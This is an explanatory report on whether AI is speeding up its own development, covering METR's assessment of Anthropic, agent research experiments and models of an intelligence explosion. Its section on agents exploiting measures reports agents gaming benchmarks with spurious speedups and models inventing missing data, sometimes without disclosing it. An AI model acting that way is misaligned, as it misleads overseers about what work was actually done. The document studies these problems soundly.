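EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and only 182 million on the tasks themselves. The short note did at least as well as all three token-intensive methods with both models and on both kinds of task, and used 66–71% fewer tokens on average.

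The comparison puts the expensive methods at a disadvantage, because each improvement had at most 89 tasks over which to recover its cost. A company that uses an improvement millions of times can afford far more checking. The agent with the note also relied on automatic tests to learn which tasks it had failed. Still, AlphaZero could keep improving without testing whether each new network was better, whereas these three methods spent most of their improvement budget on such tests.

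### When agents exploit the measure

An agent can raise its score without doing the work it is meant to measure, as some of Weco's agents did with spurious speedups. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a benchmark, SciIntegrity-Bench, in which the only honest response is to admit that the task can't be done. Seven leading models failed it 34% of the time. When data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, differing only in whether they disclosed it.

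Agents can sometimes notice that a measure has stopped working. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help and finished eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its scores on its own test kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside measure stayed the same. The system noticed this and began to treat high scores on its own test as a reason to reject a change. It could detect the problem only because it had the outside measure for comparison.

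### The apple-picking model

Even with a perfect verifier, agents may run out of improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the evaluation group METR, compare an algorithm to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is:

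h × e^(−pP − aA) + (1 − h) × e^(−pP)

- h is the share of improvements within the agents' reach.
- P and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- p and a are the rates at which people and agents find improvements for each unit of spending.

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them five times as fast as people for the same money, with a = 1 and p = 0.2. The table shows the share left on the tree:

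| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% | 26% |
| 10 | 14% | 40% | 10% |

Agents start faster, but they can never get below 40%. The best plan is to spend about the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. By that point, agents have found most of what they can, and spending a little more on people yields just as much as spending it on agents.

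In this model, a new agent produces a one-time jump. Progress then returns to the percentage rate that people can sustain, until a better agent finds improvements that the previous one could not. Running the same agent again adds little. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a week to a month of professional work would, but that two runs would not be worth twice as much.

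Their evidence includes a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible. One human contribution, a new optimiser called Muon, cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems cut the time by about 1% each with standard techniques, such as replacing slow code with calls to a faster library.

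Agents have improved since then. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, a large automated search had beaten its human baseline on the same kind of task. The model also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers and the new, easy improvements that each human discovery can create for agents to find.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, acceleration can sustain itself only if each generation of agents, without human help, improves the next one by more than the previous generation did. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' abilities.

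### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

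The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds of revision, none of the AI reviews they requested recommended acceptance, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

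The agents already had good evidence that their papers were poor, but they did not know how to improve the papers, so a better verifier would not have solved this problem. Losing a game of Go doesn't show a player how to win either, but AlphaZero could learn from millions of games.

An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. Companies have also released stronger models since August.

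### Can the loop close without people?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think agents can learn from the real world much as AlphaZero learned from games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent trained to satisfy human judges cannot discover strategies that the judges don't appreciate. They propose "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a teaching assistant could learn from exam results, and a science agent from the measured strength of a new material.

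"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) acknowledges that agents like AlphaZero never moved from games to open-ended problems. It argues that this is now possible because language models bring broad knowledge and can act on computers and learn from what happens. One example it gives is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

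Grounded rewards suit AI research in one respect, because training runs produce measurements rather than opinions. But these rewards can be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels, which might take years to show whether its plan had worked. An agent that learned from full-scale training runs would also have to wait for results, though not as long.

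At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, doubted that the whole self-improvement loop would close easily. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he thought it could close but called it "an unknown". He could see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. In natural science, people may need experiments to check a prediction, and physical hardware could slow the loop further. He also thought that coming up with the right question was "much much harder" than solving an existing problem.

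In February he proposed testing for this kind of creativity by seeing whether an AI could arrive at a theory like Einstein's relativity on its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Recursive Self-Improvement AI Draws Industry Attention*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected faster progress. He said at Davos that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months, though making chips and training models would still take time. By November he was trying to slow the loop. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, as a first step "to prevent full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and considers it hopelessly inadequate.

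In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the recent progress on Gemini. But he said people would keep overseeing the process (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends designing AI to do research with people, arguing that this is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone.

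### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks the word "self" hides how much these systems depend on things outside the model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that each self-improvement loop needs an automatic substitute for human judgement on a particular task. Such substitutes work well for code, but success with code does not imply progress in the other abilities self-improvement requires. He also warns that agents with the same training will converge on the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own speaker until only noise remains.

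Kanke's study offers some support for this warning. For one of the papers, all eight agents and teams built on the four larger models began with the same experiment. But the warning applies to a fully closed system, and AI companies keep adding outside information through tests, new data and human researchers.

Salvaggio's question about what counts as the "self" still matters for deciding whether AI is improving itself. An AI company improves through its models, tests, chips and people together, so if the "self" is the whole company, it has been improving itself for years. But the model alone still depends on people to choose its goals.

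### Could models learn research taste?

Models can perhaps learn research taste from feedback, as they learned to write code. Kanke's results partly support this. About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. They were worse at choosing among their proposals. Their first choices matched the favourites of three AI auditors more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did so more often than the experiment a model had written first.

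Training a model on the results of many small experiments could teach it a lot about which ones work. Each of Kanke's experiments took at most 45 minutes on one chip, so a company with 1,000 such chips could run a million in about a month. But the AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable, so a model trained on their verdicts could also learn their mistakes. And nobody can run a million full-scale training runs to find out which ideas work on large models.

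Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish judging a research direction from thinking of one. Judging is easier to train because people can collect examples with known verdicts. One benchmark has 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers scored for soundness. The twelve leading models tested on it were too optimistic, but a model could learn from such scores. A training set is harder to build for thinking of important questions that nobody has asked, or for noticing that a question is no longer worth answering.

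Agents can already choose their own research questions, with modest results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that did so and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. In Kanke's study, 44% of the proposed experiments were on lists of obvious follow-ups and only 5% opened a new direction. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed far more non-obvious experiments than the other models, so this ability varies even among leading models.

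AI agents may not need much research taste to speed up AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that most of this research is laborious work that yields small gains, and that people with good ideas could direct large numbers of automated researchers. In its example, human researchers make algorithms about four times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers, most of them AI, might increase the yearly gain tenfold, double it or raise it by only 20%, depending on how many useful improvements people had missed.

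## Is AI speeding up research at the companies that build it?

AI is probably speeding up research at the companies that build it. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence for it secret.

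Most other measurements show how much AI helps with the work, not how much faster the models improve. Suppose an experiment takes a week of coding followed by a three-week training run. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the coding goes seven times as fast, but the whole experiment only shrinks from 28 days to 22. Speeding up one step can also make work pile up at the next. At Anthropic, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

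### How much of the work AI does

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This amount had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude started working alone for longer periods. The timing suggests that Claude caused most of the increase.

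Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code is also for jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of work exaggerates what the company gained.

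Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how an eightfold increase in code would affect research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and results depend equally on coding and other work. In a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa tried several models, and researchers' output more than doubled in all of them.

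This conclusion depends on each new line of code being as good and concise as the old ones, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it. One reader objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones more often. If so, the extra code would be worth much less than the code people wrote before.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, and by mid-August 2026 they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. By October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from just over $600 in August.

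An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, so these figures are weak evidence of results. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. However, the company had many more chips by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

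### How often agents succeed

Without anyone stepping in, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model).

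Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the average can rise even if the agents do not improve. With success rates of 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks, agents given one monitoring task for every four inference tasks would average about 36%. If they were later given three monitoring tasks for every two inference tasks, the same agents would average about 57%. The mix of tasks at OpenAI did change between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the increase.

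The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all research. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks: 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged the results, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The two companies used different measures and different tasks, so the higher figure does not show that Anthropic's agents were better than OpenAI's.

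In Anthropic's test, every model gets the same task of speeding up training code, so a changing mix of tasks can't explain why the speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. The rise is strong evidence that Claude got better at this kind of engineering.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

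Anthropic tested its models on moments it had picked because the researcher chose badly. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

How well Claude would do in ordinary research depends on how often researchers make mistakes. If one decision in ten were a mistake like those in the first set, and the other nine were like those in the second, Claude would have the better idea only about 24% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares the older and newer models in the same situations.

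Anthropic has also let agents run an entire research project. The agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The scoring scale ran from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, closing half the gap would mean scoring 70.

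Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, but they worked far more hours than the two people, 800 in total, and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

In Anthropic's project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had no such score, and their papers were poor. Anthropic's project therefore shows that agents can do excellent research towards a measurable goal, but it is weak evidence that they can do open-ended research without people.

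### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

The best-known reason for doubt is a trial that METR published in 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

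The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's agents help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers, but by then some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. Those may have been the tasks on which AI helped most, which makes the true speedup harder to measure.

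The newer tools probably save time, but the trial shows that people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. METR cited this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

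OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer from 101 people was 40%. This trade may be easier to picture than a productivity multiplier, but it was hypothetical, and the answers still depend on how useful people believe the agents are.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting even larger gains. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

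Even if the 12-fold figure were right, the models would not improve 12 times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and part of progress comes from training models with more computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. A 12-fold increase in labour then makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 (√12) times as fast. If algorithms account for half of overall progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast.

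Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, and guesses that Anthropic would need about a 10-fold increase in labour to sustain a doubled pace. That is close to the staff's answer, but a rough model and an emoji poll could easily agree by chance. The calculation still shows that researchers could feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

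METR could study data on the models themselves instead of relying on how fast people felt they were working. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models or ask to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data.

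The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, a result of 1.9 would mean that it was now rising by 19. METR's estimates are:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
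|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. As with Elo ratings, the same progress can look faster or slower depending on the scale. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone cannot rule out an increase of only 10%.

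The lower estimate of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models would be misleading. METR did not settle on either explanation.

Data on unreleased Anthropic models made a lasting speedup more plausible, because those models kept improving at the faster pace. METR dated each one by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

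The choice of comparison period also matters. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The benchmarks are also running out of questions that models find hard, which leaves little room to show improvement, so the index could miss some of the recent progress. METR has the same problem with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

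All these benchmarks use clearly defined tasks whose answers a program or a language model can grade. METR does not know how well these tasks represent messier work. Models could be improving twice as fast as before at fixing well-described software bugs but no faster at deciding which research project to start.

Most of METR's team concluded that the pace had about doubled, based on benchmarks and on other evidence, which Anthropic would not let METR publish. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

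### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, AI has added about 0.8 times the old pace, and other causes have added 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR was confident that Anthropic had kept increasing its training compute, but no faster than before. A faster increase would have been the most natural alternative explanation, since models usually get better when companies train them with more computing power.

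AI may not be the only cause of the speedup. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the company's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. New methods can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had accelerated, apparently because companies had introduced reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI later became the main cause.

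No experiment separates these causes. The ideal test would divide a company into similar teams, take AI away from some of them for several months, and compare the models they produced. METR instead had to combine interviews, internal data and judgement. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Trying more experiments could plausibly speed up progress, but the researcher's account doesn't show by how much.

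So far, AI is mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At OpenAI, staff interviewed for its November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff also complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

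*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis, so outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how carefully it could test for them.

### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key measurements from the development process, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

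METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain where they affected its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted material. METR wrote that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

The arrangement had other weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of METR's team before or during the work. That person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. METR relies on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

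Even so, METR learned things that Anthropic had not told the public. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. A private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it said was more likely to be too high than too low, though a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

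The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI's automation of research as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

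In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's research can therefore be speeding up substantially while its models are still too limited to be very dangerous.

### Counting discoveries

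Outsiders can also look for acceleration in the results of research. In one of METR's *Notes* from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries are a better measure of progress than lines of code or hours of agent time, because an agent can produce a lot of code without discovering anything.

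AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so public data might never show a real acceleration inside a company. The number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking for them, even if each person finds only as many as before.

New results also need checking before they count as progress. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. A company that uses AI to generate many more research ideas may likewise have to spend much more time finding out which ones work.

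### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

AI can double the pace of research without making it keep rising. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year before AI helped with the research and gain 20 a year now. If they gain 20 again in each of the next two years, AI has made research twice as fast, but progress has stopped accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, the models would have to keep raising the pace without the company adding staff or chips. Anthropic kept adding both, so METR's data cannot show whether progress would have continued to speed up without those additions.

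*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. Better models have to do more useful research, that work has to increase total research effort even if computing power limits it, and the extra effort has to produce even better models.

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link, because a moderate improvement in the models greatly increased the work they could do. On the second, the findings count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent almost any speedup, though the shortage could still become a serious limit later, when AI does much more of the work. On the third, he sees only slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

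Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before METR's report, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's estimate compares one year with the period before it, and that record is too short to show whether the acceleration is compounding.

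## When would the feedback loop sustain itself?

The feedback loop would sustain itself if AI's contribution to research grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. In economists' standard model, acceleration depends on whether a ratio called the returns to research is above 1. Estimates of this ratio fall on both sides of 1, and most are too uncertain to settle the question. Even if the returns are high, a shortage of computing power for experiments could keep progress from accelerating.

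### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model's main equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power.
- dA/dt is how fast A is increasing.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive it is.
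- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same team achieves the same percentage gain every year. If β is above 0, its percentage gains shrink as A grows.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, progress slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, their labour is L = C × A, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting this into the equation gives:

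dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, this rate rises as A grows whenever λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| λ | β | Returns to research (λ/β) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
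|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.93 times | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | The same | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.07 times | 84 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. The next doubling then takes three months in the top row and a year in the bottom row, although the two values of β differ by only 0.2. In the top row, the equation makes A infinite after seven and a half years, so it must stop describing reality before then.

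The returns to research determine whether progress accelerates, but not by how much. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the returns are still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, rather than 0.93 times.

Papers on this subject define r in two ways. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) defines it as λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it as the exponent 1+λ−β. The two definitions are easy to confuse because the critical value is 1 in both. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, r is 2.5 by the first definition and 1.3 by the second.

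The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. A measures efficiency, so a higher A gives a company more AI researchers but not smarter ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates from chess and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the returns for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat. Stockfish is the measured case closest to AlphaZero, but its gains come from a research loop in which people propose and test changes to the code.

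The Stockfish estimate measures progress by the engine's rating gains from 2013 to 2024, converted into savings in computing power at about 100 Elo points per doubling of efficiency. It measures research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's testing platform. The best fit was λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, which gives returns of about 0.82. If AI took over this research under the standard model, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last. But the standard error is 0.15, so the data do not rule out returns of 1 or slightly more.

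A simpler method gives a very different answer of 2.4, by dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%). This shortcut works only if both have been growing steadily for a long time. Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Even the more careful estimate has weaknesses. Contributors may run more tests when progress looks promising, in which case some of the causation runs the other way. Tests use computing power as well as people's ideas, so the estimate does not isolate the returns to labour.

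| Field | Best estimate of the returns | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.82 | About 0.6 to 1.1, from the standard error |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the practice needed | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

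Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Apart from chess, each estimate is based on a single average rate of progress and a count of people who published in the field. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. For the whole US economy, they found returns of about 0.25, but only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use returns of exactly 1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and chips have also roughly tripled, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of these inputs gives 1. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would give returns from 0.4 to 2.1. The same shortcut gave a misleading answer for Stockfish.

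### Eth and Davidson's case for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could set off an intelligence explosion without any new chips. In their example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

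Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

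Eth and Davidson thought the returns were probably above 1. They relied largely on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, especially the one for image recognition, and on a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that found returns at least as high for language models. They added that these figures cover only efficiency gains, while the most useful advances have given AI new abilities. However, the image-recognition estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one.

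Eth and Davidson expected a burst of progress even before any feedback. Training a leading model takes so many chips that the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy could do a top researcher's work, the research workforce would suddenly be far larger, and they guessed that software efficiency might then double every month or two instead of every six months.

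After such a burst, even a loop that is slowing down could produce large gains. If returns are 0.7, λ is 1 and software efficiency first doubles in 30 days, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in 300 days and then improve more slowly. With returns of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later tried to forecast the speed and size of such an explosion in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* One reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI laboratories to guess, and worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. That warning is fair for this whole area, because a small change in one guessed number can change the forecast from progress that dies out to an explosion.

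### Would experiments run short of computing power?

The standard model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. If better algorithms let a company run 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, for instance by choosing better experiments or designing more informative small tests.

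Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Research effort then increases as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
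| σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| σ = 2 (easy to replace) | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a loop with fixed chips would explode:

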